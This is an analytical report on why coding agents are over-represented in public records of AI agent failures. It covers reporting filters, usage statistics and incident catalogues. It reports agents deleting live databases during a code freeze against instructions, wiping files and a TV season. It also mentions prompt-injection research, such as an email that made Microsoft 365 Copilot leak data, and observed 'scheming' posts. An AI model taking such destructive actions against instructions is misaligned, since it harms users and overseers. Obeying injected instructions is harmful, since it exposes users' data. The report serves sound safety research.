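# Over-representation of coding agents in the public record of AI agent failures

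## How an agent failure becomes a public record

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running code, sending messages or filling in web forms. A chatbot that can open a customer's order and refund it is an agent, but one that only explains the shop's returns policy is not. An agent fails when it does something that its user or other people affected did not want, or when it wrongly reports what it did.

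Much of what the public knows about agent failures comes from coding agents, which people use mainly to write, change and run software. In one well-known case from July 2025, a coding agent on Replit, a website for building software, reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything, despite repeated instructions to leave things alone. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), which describes a catalogue of such events, opens with this case.

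Coding agents may be this prominent because people use them more than other agents, because they fail more often per task, or because their failures are easier to notice and publish. Heavier use or a higher failure rate would produce more coding failures, while easier reporting would only increase the share that gets published. Over-representation is therefore a hypothesis, and it could hold for some collections of reports but not others.

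### Five kinds of agent

Definitions of "agent" vary in strictness. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) defines agents loosely, as AI systems that accomplish tasks by autonomously interacting with the world. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which documents 30 products, is stricter. To be included, a product had to be able to make at least three tool calls (single actions taken through a tool) on its own. It also needed write access to a computer, so that it could make changes as well as produce text.

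Sorted by the work they do, five kinds matter here.

- Coding agents work on software, usually for a programmer. An everyday failure, which Ezell and colleagues describe, is a bug left in place because the agent never saw all the error messages.
- Customer-service agents deal with a company's customers. In another of Ezell and colleagues' examples, a support agent normally looks up the order history before it gives advice. A cap on the number of lookups sometimes blocks it, and the customer gets generic advice instead.
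- Browsing agents operate websites on someone's behalf: they search, fill in forms and buy. One might order the wrong size, or buy something the user only wanted to price.
- Office agents handle email, calendars, documents and spreadsheets. One might send a draft contract to the wrong Maria.
- Operations agents look after running systems such as servers, databases and cloud accounts. Ezell and colleagues mention an agent with remote access to a user's machine that made changes nobody intended and left the computer unusable.

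It is hard to define which agent failures count as coding failures. A definition by product would include every failure of Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent) or Cursor (an AI code editor), whatever the task. A definition by task would include only failures in software work, with any product. A definition by user would include any failure where the user was a developer.

All three ways of classifying a failure agree when it is a bug in a program, but they disagree in the cases that make headlines. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reported in April 2026 that Cursor had wiped a company's database in nine seconds. This is a coding failure by product, but by task it looks more like an operations failure, since looking after a live database is an administrator's job and every line of the company's code may have been fine. The same is true of the Replit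 deletion. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes a less clear case, in which an agent with access to a production server reportedly erased a finished season of television. By task this is operations, and a television production is not a software project, but the failure would still be classified as coding by product if the agent turned out to be a coding product.

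Researchers differ on which tools count as coding agents. Staufer and colleagues left out coding-only tools such as GitHub Copilot but included Claude Code, because it can do general-purpose tasks through code, and filed it among chat applications. A catalogue that sorts by product will therefore show more coding failures than one that sorts by task, even if both start from the same events. Going by main use, the Replit and Cursor deletions are failures of coding agents in an operations task, and both the agent type and the task are worth recording.

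### Six filters

Most failures leave no public trace. A record is one entry about one failure in a public collection, after the collection's editors have merged duplicates. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the path from failure to record as a funnel with six filters. Someone must be able to detect the harm, and someone must recognise it as an AI failure (attribution). Documentation of the failure must be created and survive (recording), and it must reach someone who reports it (disclosure). A database must take in the report (capture), and the report must fit the database's definitions (scope).

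Mengesha and colleagues meant their funnel to cover AI incidents of every sort, from credit scoring to car crashes. Applying it to a developer, an online shopper and an office clerk takes some guesswork, and the reasoning below about who probably passes each filter is not based on measurements.

Developers are more likely to notice an agent's failure because software failures are often obvious. The program crashes, a test fails, or the files are gone. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes a developer whose files Claude Code allegedly deleted, a loss that is hard to overlook. A shopper whose browsing agent missed a cheaper flight still gets a valid ticket and sees nothing wrong. A clerk who asks for a summary of a long contract to avoid reading it is badly placed to notice that the summary omits a clause. In silent failures like these, the people affected either don't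 notice the problem or don't recognise that the agent caused it. Code can also fail silently, as when a security hole goes unnoticed for years in a working program.

Someone who started an agent and watched it type commands can easily attribute a failure to it. For the 48,000 deleted files, SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* also gave a mechanism, attributing the loss to the agent's handling of junctions, which are folder entries that point to other folders. A customer in a support chat, by contrast, may not even know that an agent was involved. Staufer and colleagues found that most of the agents in their index do not, by default, disclose to end users or third parties that they are AI. A clerk who finds a wrong figure in a shared spreadsheet will suspect a colleague or a formula first. Journalists can get attribution wrong too. Mallett's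 article describes Cursor as a product that Anthropic operates, although a different company, Anysphere, developed it.

At the recording stage, the main difference is who holds the evidence. An agent's actions usually leave a session log, which stores its exchange with the user and everything it did. A developer often has that log on the same machine as the damage and can paste it into a post. The retailer holds the shopper's conversation on its servers, and an employer holds the clerk's. Ezell and colleagues similarly complain that, because reporting to incident databases is generally voluntary, entries usually lack sensitive material such as an agent's written reasoning, which an investigator would most want to see.

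The gap between coding agents and other agents is probably widest at disclosure. Many software products have a public issue tracker, where a developer who reports a fault may get it fixed, so asking for help also puts the failure on record. A shopper whose order goes wrong complains to the shop, gets a refund and has no reason to tell anyone else. A clerk who admits to sending a contract to the wrong person risks embarrassment or worse. Developers can also have reasons not to disclose a failure, since a programmer at a bank has the same duty of confidentiality as a clerk there.

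The law does little to even this out. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the EU AI Act obliges some companies to report serious incidents to authorities, but nobody has a mandate to publish those reports. None of these laws covers a mishandled refund, and the Californian and New York ones apply only to a handful of frontier developers and very grave events.

Which failures a catalogue records depends on what its contributors read. The AI Incident Database (AIID), one of the best-known incident catalogues, relies on submissions. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 of them, of which 123 named contributors had supplied 4,932, mostly by coming across an article and sending it in. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) also found that a handful of people had submitted hundreds of reports each, while most had submitted one. The most active were or had been editors of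 the database. People who volunteer for such work plausibly read the technology press and programmers' social media, and much less plausibly the review page of a furniture shop. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses language models to sort clusters of news articles from a commercial news service, so it includes a failure only if a journalist wrote about it. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source for their own registry, including reports about coding agents.

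Scope, the last factor, gives developers a smaller advantage. The AIID includes events involving alleged harm, or near harm, to people, property or the environment. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues) gives a self-driving car that runs red lights without hitting anyone as an example of near harm. The OECD's definition of an incident requires actual harm of a listed type, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rights or damage to property, and it classes events that could plausibly have led to harm as "hazards". A deleted database is clearly damage to property. Twenty minutes lost to a useless support agent is hardly an incident, but neither is an afternoon a programmer loses to a bad code change, and surely most coding failures are of that sort. Issue trackers record such failures, but incident catalogues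 mostly do not.

Mengesha and colleagues' description of the incident most likely to reach a database counts against this reasoning. They list harm that is acute, dramatic, novel and unambiguously due to AI, but also consumer-facing, with vocal, well-resourced, English-speaking victims. Their example, a chatbot whose shocking answer goes viral, is much closer to a customer-service agent than to a coding agent. A catalogue that relies on general news may therefore be more likely to include an airline's rude chatbot than a programmer's lost files. The lost files are still far more likely to be reported on GitHub, which hosts most public issue trackers.

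### The arithmetic

Mengesha and colleagues also warn that a raw count of incidents mixes three things: how much people use a system, how often it does harm per use, and how readily the harm gets observed and reported. As a formula:

expected records = exposure × failure rate × reporting probability

Exposure is the amount of use in which a failure could have occurred. One can count it in runs, tool calls, conversations or people, as long as the failure rate is per the same unit. The unit matters a good deal when comparing kinds of agent, because a single coding run may contain hundreds of tool calls and a refund only two or three. The reporting probability is the chance that a failure that happened ends up as a record. It is the product of the six filters, where each factor is the chance that a failure passes that filter given that it has passed all the earlier ones:

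$$r = r_{\text{detect}} \times r_{\text{attribute}} \times r_{\text{record}} \times r_{\text{disclose}} \times r_{\text{capture}} \times r_{\text{scope}}$$

Because the factors multiply, modest differences at each step become a very large difference at the end. The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose there are two kinds of agent, A, whose users behave like developers, and B, whose users behave like shoppers. People run each kind 500,000 times, and each fails in 2% of its runs. The table groups the six filters into three pairs: noticing (detection and attribution), publishing (recording and disclosure) and cataloguing (capture and scope).

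| | Kind A | Kind B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Failures, at 2% | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Noticed (chance 0.6 for A, 0.2 for B) | 6,000 | 2,000 |
| Published (0.01 for A, 0.001 for B) | 60 | 2 |
| Catalogued (0.5 for A, 0.25 for B) | 30 | 0.5 |

The two kinds of agent are equally used and equally unreliable, but kind A's failures are 3 times as likely to be noticed, 10 times as likely to be published once noticed, and twice as likely to be catalogued once published. They are therefore 60 times as likely to enter the catalogue, which would contain an average of 30 records of kind A's failures and half a record of the other kind's. Anyone who read the catalogue as a sample of failures would conclude that kind A accounts for about 98% of them, when it actually accounts for half.

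Suppose that kind B is much worse and fails in 20% of its runs. It then has 100,000 failures, ten times as many as A, but the expected number of records is 5, compared with 30 for A. Even if every run of B failed, the expected number would be 25, still fewer than for A.

If failures reach the catalogue independently of one another, the number of records roughly follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. With 0.5 records expected for kind B, the chance of finding none is $e^{-0.5}$, or about 61%, even after ten thousand failures.

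If B failed 20% of the time, the expected number of records would be 5 and the chance of finding none would be below 1%, so an empty catalogue would be decent evidence that B's failure rate is lower than that. At a failure rate of 12%, the expected number would be 3 and the chance of finding none would be 5%. By the usual statistical standard, zero records would therefore rule out only failure rates above 12%, and even that assumes B's reporting probability is known. If the true probability were a fifth of the assumed one, the bound would rise to 60%. Nobody has a good figure for the reporting probability of any kind of agent, and an error in it affects every estimate of failures based on records.

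The formula also separates two complaints that people tend to run together. The first is that a kind of agent has a larger share of the records than of the failures. Use and failure rate have no bearing on this, since both are already in the count of failures, and the only possible cause is a higher reporting probability. This is over-representation in the plain sense of the word. The second complaint is that a kind of agent has a larger share of the records than of the use. That can happen because its failures are easier to report, but also because it really does fail more often, in which case the record is giving a fair warning. For two kinds of agent the relations are:

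$$\frac{\text{records}_A}{\text{records}_B} = \frac{\text{failures}_A}{\text{failures}_B} \times \frac{r_A}{r_B} = \frac{\text{use}_A}{\text{use}_B} \times \frac{f_A}{f_B} \times \frac{r_A}{r_B}$$

where $f$ is the failure rate and $r$ the reporting probability. The two measures can even point in opposite directions. If A fails half as often as B per run but its failures are one and a half times as likely to become records, then A is over-represented relative to failures and under-represented relative to use. This matters in practice because data on use, patchy as they are, exist, whereas a full count of failures does not exist for any kind of agent. A comparison of records with use can show that something is lopsided without showing whether the cause is the agents or the reporting.

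Unlike the formula, real catalogues do not treat every failure as a separate event. Paeth and colleagues note that when a system has millions of users, even a small chance of error can affect thousands of people in nearly the same way, and they propose indexing such repeats as "variants" of a known incident. Kumar and colleagues merge multiple reports of one event and give a campaign with many parts a single record. This is sensible, but it means that a thousand customers who get the same wrong answer from the same support agent may add only one record, while a thousand developers who lose different projects could in principle add a thousand. If customer-service failures are more uniform than coding failures, merging shrinks their number further. The OECD's monitor can instead overcount, because it groups articles within a rolling four-day window and may therefore list an event that stays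 in the news for weeks as several entries.

Mengesha and colleagues' case study suggests that a reporting probability as low as 0.00005, the figure for kind B in the example, is plausible. The study covers chatbots and self-harm rather than agents, but the arithmetic is the same. They found two entries in the AIID that fully matched their question for 2024 and twelve for 2025. They then used OpenAI's published figures and web traffic data to estimate how many conversations in the United States involved a user seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and in how many of those the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. They estimated about 4 million conversations and 2.4 million bad responses for 2024, and 12 million and 4 million for 2025. The database therefore had roughly one entry per million bad responses in 2024. From 2024 to 2025, the entries rose sixfold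 while the share of conversations that went wrong fell from 60% to about a third. The estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures to every other company's chatbots, but they would have to be very wrong for the database count to be a good guide to the rate.

Mengesha and colleagues deal with the unknown reporting probability by comparing one period with the next. If the bias stays the same from year to year, it cancels when one year's figure is divided by the other's. This is a reasonable way to track a single kind of system over time, but it does not help compare coding agents with customer-service agents, because their biases are suspected to differ.

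### What aviation and drug safety say about counting reports

Older reporting systems also met this problem. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others voluntarily report things that went wrong, and NASA removes the names. To encourage reports, the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), waives the penalty for most inadvertent violations if the person reports within ten days. The system received 106,087 reports in 2023, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*.

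The FAA advises against using reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) to determine distributions or trends, partly because the motivation to report "can differ considerably between different segments of the aviation community". The same concern applies to developers and clerks reporting agent failures. In 2020, airline flight crews filed 52.9% of ASRS reports and maintenance staff filed 3.3%, according to *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* (Hooey, 2021). This is poor evidence that sixteen times as much goes wrong in the cockpit as in maintenance. The number of reports also depends on how much people fly. It fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, which Hooey attributes to the drop in flying during the pandemic.

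The later filters also have counterparts in aviation. Under the FAA's *Business Rules* for the data, fewer than 20% of submitted reports enter the database. Reports of actual accidents go to the National Transportation Safety Board instead of being processed, so the database omits the worst events by design.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which collects reports of drug side effects, tells users of its public database that nobody can estimate from the reports how often a side effect occurs. The FDA's *Drug Adverse Event Overview* adds that common products may have more reports simply because more people take them, and that the total has probably grown because reporting has improved. A report by the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, estimated that less than 10% of actual events reach the database and called the estimates of exposure uncertain. The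 FDA has also said that the system may miss safety problems affecting groups of people who report less than others.

All of these bodies consider their reports useful. The FAA considers them very effective for identifying hazards and the precursors of accidents. Hooey quotes Charlie Billings, who helped design the aviation system and thought the reports' value lay in careful study of the narratives, not in "counting adverse events". Kumar and colleagues cite the aviation system as a precedent for their own registry and decline to estimate failure rates from the registry. By the same reasoning, a detailed account of a coding agent deleting a database is good evidence that this can happen and how, whatever the other entries in the catalogue are about.

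The obvious way to get rates is to ask a sample of people what went wrong instead of waiting for reports. NASA tried this too, with a large telephone survey of pilots. A National Academies committee reviewed the survey and found that a substantial fraction of the answers were implausibly large, both for the number of events and for the hours flown. It also found that the list NASA sampled from had produced a biased sample, with too many pilots who flew wide-body aircraft.

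## How much agent activity is coding

If every kind of agent failed equally often, and every failure were equally likely to become public, each kind's share of the records would match its share of use. Heavy use alone would then explain why coding agents are so prominent, provided that coding is most of what agents do. Published estimates of the coding share range from about 9% of sessions in one office product to 90% of downloads of public agent tools. They differ so much mainly because the researchers counted different things.

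### Counting tool calls

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that software engineering accounted for nearly 50% of a random sample of 998,481 tool calls. The calls, mostly from late 2025 and early 2026, came from Anthropic's public API, the paid interface through which other companies' software sends requests to Claude models. Claude sorted the calls by field. Business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each made up no more than a few percentage points.

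The researchers counted single calls because they could not reliably tell which requests belonged to the same piece of work. They acknowledge that this gives too much weight to work with many sequential steps, such as software engineering. Anthropic's March 2026 Economic Index report describes a related effect in Claude Code, which splits coding work into smaller API calls that are then labelled as separate tasks.

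The sample also covers only Anthropic's models, which programmers seem to especially like. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a Stack Overflow survey of more than 30,000 developers in which Claude Code was the leading coding agent, at 66%. Coding's share could therefore be higher at Anthropic than elsewhere. But *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), which compares usage studies, reports that programming also accounted for 58% of the tokens (the small units of text that models read and write) on OpenRouter, a marketplace for many companies' models. This is only weak evidence that coding's share is similarly high elsewhere, because counting tokens also gives more weight to long jobs and OpenRouter's customers are themselves developers.

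The calls include tests as well as ordinary use. Anthropic's researchers could not separate the two, and they suspect that several of the riskiest groups of calls came from security evaluations. If an agent steals a fake password in a test, the call counts as activity even though it endangers nobody.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* overstates the result. Slightly more than half of the calls were either outside software engineering or had no identifiable field. Many small fields can add up to a lot of use, particularly if their agents need few calls to finish a job.

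### Counting tools

Stein, a researcher at the UK government's AI Security Institute, studied the tools available to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside services. An MCP server is a program that offers an agent one or more tools for tasks such as reading a calendar or sending a payment. Stein collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 servers published by February 2026, mostly on GitHub, and used a language model to assign each tool to a type of work. Software development and other IT work accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. Business management, finance and customer service together accounted for 18% of the tools and 5% of server downloads.

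Stein's category is wider than coding. It covers designing, implementing and maintaining IT systems of all sorts, including search and security tools. The model's labels are also rough. Fourteen experts checked samples and agreed with 78% of the labels, but their agreement with one another was only modest (0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

The bigger problem is that the data leave out private tools, an omission Stein acknowledges. Programmers habitually publish code on GitHub, but a bank that builds a refund tool for its own support agent has no reason to publish it and several reasons to keep it private.

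Download numbers skew the count further toward coding. Stein took them from the two package libraries that programmers use to install software, and could match them to only 3,854 of the servers. A typical download is a programmer adding a server to a coding agent on a fresh virtual machine, so setting up a hundred machines can add a hundred downloads. An office worker who switches on a ready-made calendar connection in a chatbot adds none, and neither does a remotely hosted tool, however many customers it serves.

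Stein checked for this bias with figures from Smithery, a registry that counts uses of servers, including remotely hosted ones. IT tools made up 80% of uses there, compared with 90% of downloads. Stein calls the download sample slightly biased towards developers, which seems too mild, since the share for all other work is 20% in the Smithery figures, twice the 10% in the download sample. Smithery is also a site for developers, so even 80% is probably too high for agents in general.

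Many tools also have no fixed purpose. By the end of the period, general-purpose servers, such as those that let an agent control a browser, made up half of downloads. Stein concedes that nobody can tell from the tool what an agent did with it. The same browser tool can test a company's web page or order groceries. Stein's figures are good evidence of what developers equip their agents to do, but the 90% is a poor estimate of how much of the world's agent use is coding.

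### Counting people, sessions and organisations

The search company Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, with a built-in agent. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (2025), the largest study of browsing agents so far, covers hundreds of millions of interactions with it. When Stein converted the results to standard occupational groups, the computing group accounted for 28.8% of the agent's users and 30.4% of its queries.

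Both numbers appear to describe people's jobs rather than their tasks. *AI Agent Adoption Study*, a summary of the research, reports that digital technology workers make up 28% of adopters and that 57% of queries are about productivity and learning. A programmer who has Comet book a flight would therefore count towards the 30%, and the share of Comet's work that is coding is probably much lower.

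In a survey of about 9,700 Claude users in Anthropic's June 2026 Economic Index report, a similar share, roughly 30%, had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of American workers. Anthropic left out people with fewer than five sessions in the period, so the survey describes regular users. On both platforms, technical workers are heavily over-represented compared with the workforce but are still a minority of users.

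Software development makes up a small share of sessions with Cowork, an agent for documents, spreadsheets and similar office work. Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* (2026) classified 1.2 million sessions from May 2026. Business processes, such as reconciling spreadsheets or compiling updates into a report, accounted for 33.4%, and writing and other content for 16.4%. Software development accounted for 8.7%, and running software systems (much the same as the work of operations agents) for another 7%. Anthropic sampled a fixed maximum number of sessions per hour, so the sample can't be used to compare Cowork's total usage with Claude Code's.

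Customer support made up only 0.8% of Cowork sessions, but this figure doesn't measure how common customer-service agents are. A company that wants an agent to answer its customers would normally build one on an API or buy one from a specialist vendor, while an employee using Cowork is more likely to be drafting a single reply.

Another way to measure agent activity is to count the organisations that use agents. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had agents in deployment, and interviewed 20 teams. Stein reports that, of the 69 people who answered the question about field, 48% named technology, 44% finance and banking, 42% corporate services and 17% legal compliance. The shares add up to more than 100% because the fields overlap. The gap between technology and finance is about three respondents. The dominance of software more or less disappears in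 a count like this, because a bank with one modest agent counts as much as a software company whose agents make millions of calls.

Some large streams of activity don't fit any of these categories. Atlassian, whose products many companies use to organise projects, reports that its MCP server has over a million users a month and handles more than five million tool calls every working day from agents such as Claude and Cursor. Some of these calls presumably read bug reports for a programmer and others update a manager's schedule, but the total doesn't show how many are of each kind.

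### How the share changes with the unit

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, accounts for a larger share of output tokens than of users. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's data to compare Codex with ChatGPT over 28 days in June 2026. Among people with personal accounts who used either product, fewer than 1% had used Codex, but it generated 16.5% of the output tokens. Among people with accounts through an organisation, 17.3% had used Codex, and it generated 63.3% of the tokens.

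For personal accounts, this means that someone who used Codex generated at least about twenty times as many tokens there as the average ChatGPT user generated in ChatGPT. Codex's share also depends on how it is averaged. The average engineer with an organisational account produced 26.8% of their tokens in Codex, yet Codex accounted for 88.3% of these engineers' total tokens, because those who use it use it so heavily. *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (2026) found a similar gap on a research computing cluster where people run coding agents, with agents accounting for 19.5% of users and 55.8% of submitted jobs.

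People use Codex for some tasks other than coding, and ChatGPT sometimes uses tools as an agent would. Johnston and colleagues found that 60.3% of Codex turns (a turn is one request and the response to it) used an external tool, as did 21.9% of ChatGPT turns. ChatGPT would therefore have more tool-using turns than Codex if it had more than about 2.75 times as many turns overall, which seems likely given how many more people use it. Many of ChatGPT's tool-using turns are probably simple web searches, which a strict definition of an agent would exclude. Including them would make coding's share of agent activity much smaller.

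None of the usage studies above gives comparable figures for coding and customer service, so some of the figures in this comparison are invented. Suppose that agents make a million tool calls a day, of which 500,000 are for coding and 30,000 (3%) are for customer service, in line with Anthropic's results. Suppose also that a coding run takes 50 calls and a customer service conversation takes 3, and that each developer starts five runs a day and each customer has one conversation. Finally, suppose that a typical company has 10 developers using agents and a typical retailer's agent serves 1,000 customers a day.

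| Unit | Coding | Customer service | Coding share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 500,000 | 30,000 | 94% |
| Runs or conversations | 10,000 | 10,000 | 50% |
| People | 2,000 | 10,000 | 17% |
| Organisations | 200 | 10 | 95% |

The same day's activity is 94% coding or 17% coding, depending on the unit counted. The share doesn't rise or fall steadily as the units get larger. Coding dominates again when organisations are counted because, on these assumptions, developers are spread over many companies, while a single retailer's agent talks to many people.

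Whether coding agents are prominent because of heavy use or because of frequent failure also depends on the unit. Suppose that one call in a thousand goes badly wrong, whatever the agent is doing. There would be 500 mistakes in coding and 30 in customer service. Measured per call, the two kinds of agent are equally reliable, and coding has more mistakes only because it has more use. Measured per run, use is equal, but coding agents make 5 mistakes in every 100 runs and customer-service agents make 0.3 in every 100 conversations, so coding agents look almost 17 times worse. In the formula for expected records, switching from calls to runs lowers coding's relative exposure and raises its relative failure rate, although the agents and their mistakes are the same.

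The best unit to count depends on the question. Tool calls are suited to measuring how often an agent takes a wrong step, such as deleting the wrong file or refunding the wrong order. Someone deciding whether to give an agent a whole job would want to count runs, since a run that ends badly is a failure however many good steps came before it. A consumer agency would want to count people. A company or its insurer would want to know how many of the organisations that deploy an agent have a serious incident in a year.

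The irreversible action would be the best unit for measuring damage that nobody can undo. Anthropic's researchers estimated that only 0.8% of the tool calls in their sample were irreversible, and gave an email to a customer as an example. Programmers can usually restore an earlier version of a file, so coding's share of irreversible actions could be well below its share of all calls. But some coding agents work on things without a backup, as in the cases of the deleted databases.

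An incident catalogue mostly counts events, and an event is usually one run that went wrong, so the number of runs is the natural measure of exposure to compare it with. The exception is when a catalogue's editors merge thousands of identical customer complaints into one record, which makes the number of deployed systems a better comparison. The usage studies don't give the share of runs across all products that are coding.

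The available shares still put some limits on how much heavy use could explain. Suppose 80% of the records in a catalogue concern coding agents. If coding were 90% of use, as in Stein's downloads, coding agents would have fewer records than their use would predict. If it were 50%, as in Anthropic's tool calls, they would have four times as many records per unit of use as other agents, and some mix of more frequent failure and easier reporting would have to explain the difference. If it were 30%, roughly the share of technical workers among users of Comet and Claude, they would have about nine times as many records per unit of use.

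The 50% figure is the most useful of these because it comes from a random sample of what agents did. If failures rise in proportion to the number of actions, heavy use alone could plausibly bring coding agents to about half of the records. Heavy use would explain less, perhaps much less, if failures rise with the number of jobs or people instead.

### Growth among people who don't program

These shares are also changing quickly. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported more than 5 million weekly Codex users. About 20% were knowledge workers, who mainly used it for reports, spreadsheets, presentations and contracts, and their number was growing more than three times as fast as that of developers. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents*, reported 137-fold growth in use by non-developers and pointed out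 that all these figures come from OpenAI. OpenAI sells Codex and has an interest in showing that it is for everyone. The 137-fold growth also partly reflects a very small starting point.

Johnston and colleagues found that OpenAI's legal and recruiting staff hardly used Codex in January 2026. By early April it produced about 20% of the output tokens in such departments, and about 75% within another month. OpenAI's staff have unlimited use, training sessions and colleagues who build the product, so other companies may take much longer to adopt it. In outside organisations, Codex produced only 1.9% of the average legal worker's tokens.

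Coding has been growing as well. *Detecting Shadow AI* cites an estimate that between 22.2% and 28.7% of 128,018 GitHub projects use coding agents. An Anthropic report on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions adds that the share of projects with coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025, and that Claude Code users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Software work is still the most common use of Codex among all the groups Johnston and colleagues studied. Coding's share of tool calls need not fall as the number of non-programmers grows faster, provided programmers keep giving their agents longer jobs. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the share of people with personal Codex accounts who made at least one request for work that would take an experienced person a full day rose from 2.1% to 25.6%.

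The spread to other professions makes it harder to match use with failures. When a recruiter asks Codex to merge two spreadsheets and it loses half the candidates, that is a coding failure by product but not by task or user. When someone has Cowork write a program and it fails, that is a coding failure by task but not by product. Anyone who divides failure records by use has to classify both the same way and take both from the same months. The tool-call sample and Stein's collection both end by February 2026, before much of the growth in office use, so they are a poor basis for judging failures from the second half of the year.

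## Incident catalogues and social media reports

Coding accounts for about half of agents' tool calls in the best available sample, so a catalogue in which coding agents account for much more than half of the failures would need further explanation. The maintainers of the main public collections do not publish coding's share of their records, but the published material allows a rough count for two collections. Coding agents account for 12 of 26 incidents in one and 14 of 23 in the other.

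Four collections get their records from different groups: security researchers, users of the social network X, AI companies, and journalists. If coding agents dominated all four, the habits of any one group would be a poor explanation for it.

### A registry made up mostly of weaknesses

For the Agent Incident Registry, Kumar and colleagues gathered 602 candidate events from 2022 to September 2026 and merged the duplicates, which left 487 records. Each record needs a working link to a source and a word-for-word quotation that supports it. The curators set aside another 52 leads that lacked such a source.

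Each record also has one or more labels for the part of the system involved, from a list of twelve "attack surfaces". Some are kinds of agent, such as coding agents, browser agents, enterprise assistants and autonomous operations. Others are components, such as plug-ins, MCP servers and memory stores. Kumar and colleagues do not report how many records have each label. Anyone with their dataset could count them, but the counts would be hard to interpret because a malicious plug-in for a coding agent could be labelled under plug-ins, coding agents or both. There is also no label for customer service, so a shop's support agent would presumably be labelled as a consumer chatbot or an enterprise assistant.

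They do report how the events became public:

| How the event became public | Records | Records with realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack, or attempted attack, seen in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Responsible disclosures and research demonstrations account for 285 of the 487 records but only 5 of the 184 with realised harm. This follows almost directly from the definitions. In a responsible disclosure, a researcher finds a weakness in a product and tells the company, ideally before anyone exploits it. Kumar and colleagues count harm as realised only if a real party suffered a consequence, so a successful demonstration on a live product does not qualify. In June 2025, for example, researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data without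 the user clicking on anything. The registry lists this as a demonstrated weakness because nobody documented harm to a customer. The five exceptions are mostly cases where the research affected people outside the study. In one, code controlled by the "attacker" ran on the machines of 16 people who had not agreed to take part.

These 285 records therefore mainly reflect where security researchers look. In 336 of the registry's records, a generative AI system itself took the action. A single independent research site was the first source for 75 of those, none of which involved realised harm, and the ten largest publishers account for 170 of the 336. A researcher who spends a month testing coding agents can noticeably raise these agents' share of such a registry, even if the agents fail no more often than before. Coding agents are also convenient to test because a researcher can install one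 on a spare laptop, whereas probing a bank's support agent without permission could be a crime.

The 92 failures without an attacker are closer to what most people mean by an agent failing. They include destructive commands and material that agents published without being asked. Kumar and colleagues don't break these down by surface either, but they do report what kind of system was involved. In 44 of the 92, it was a physical machine that did not use generative AI. A generative system took the action in 38, and in the remaining 10 the AI did not itself act. Even if all 38 were coding failures, they would be less than half of the 82 cases in which a machine acted. Nobody has published coding's share of the 38, which would be the useful figure. With so few records, that share would have a margin of error of up to about 16 percentage points either way.

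Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which creates a conflict of interest in what they collect and how they label it. If this affected the registry, it more likely added attacks than accidents.

#### The comparison with InjecAgent

Kumar and colleagues used the registry to check what InjecAgent, a well-known test suite, leaves out. The suite consists of 1,054 cases in which an agent uses a tool whose output contains an attacker's instructions. The researchers matched 434 cases to enterprise assistants, 434 to browser agents and 186 to coding agents, and none to the other nine surfaces. Because every case has an attacker, the suite does not cover the kinds of failure seen in the 92 incidents without one. An agent could pass all 1,054 tests and still delete a database during a code freeze. To cover such failures, Kumar and colleagues suggest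 tests that contain no hostile content and instead vary the workload, the agent's permissions, the state of the system and the options for recovery.

InjecAgent pairs each of 17 user tools with each of 62 attacks. Three of the tools are coding tools, so coding accounts for 186 test cases, or 17.6% of the total. This share depends only on the choice of tools, and with ten coding tools among the 17 it would have been 59%. It is therefore not a neutral benchmark against which to judge a higher coding share in the news.

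### Screenshots on X

The Loss of Control Observatory collects posts in which people describe their own agents' behaviour. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs built the prototype at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London and describe it in *Scheming in the wild* (2026). They looked for "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what the user or developer wants. They also counted related behaviour, such as openly ignoring an instruction.

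The researchers began with 3,391,950 posts on X from October 2025 to March 2026. Each post mentioned AI, contained a term suggesting scheming or a reaction such as shock, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. A cheap language model discarded the clearly irrelevant posts, leaving 183,420, which Claude Opus 4.6 scored from 0 to 9. A score of at least 5 meant that there was clear evidence and that scheming-related behaviour was a more plausible explanation than an ordinary error; 895 posts met this threshold. The researchers then merged duplicates and removed experiments, leaving 698 incidents, or about one for every 4,900 posts collected.

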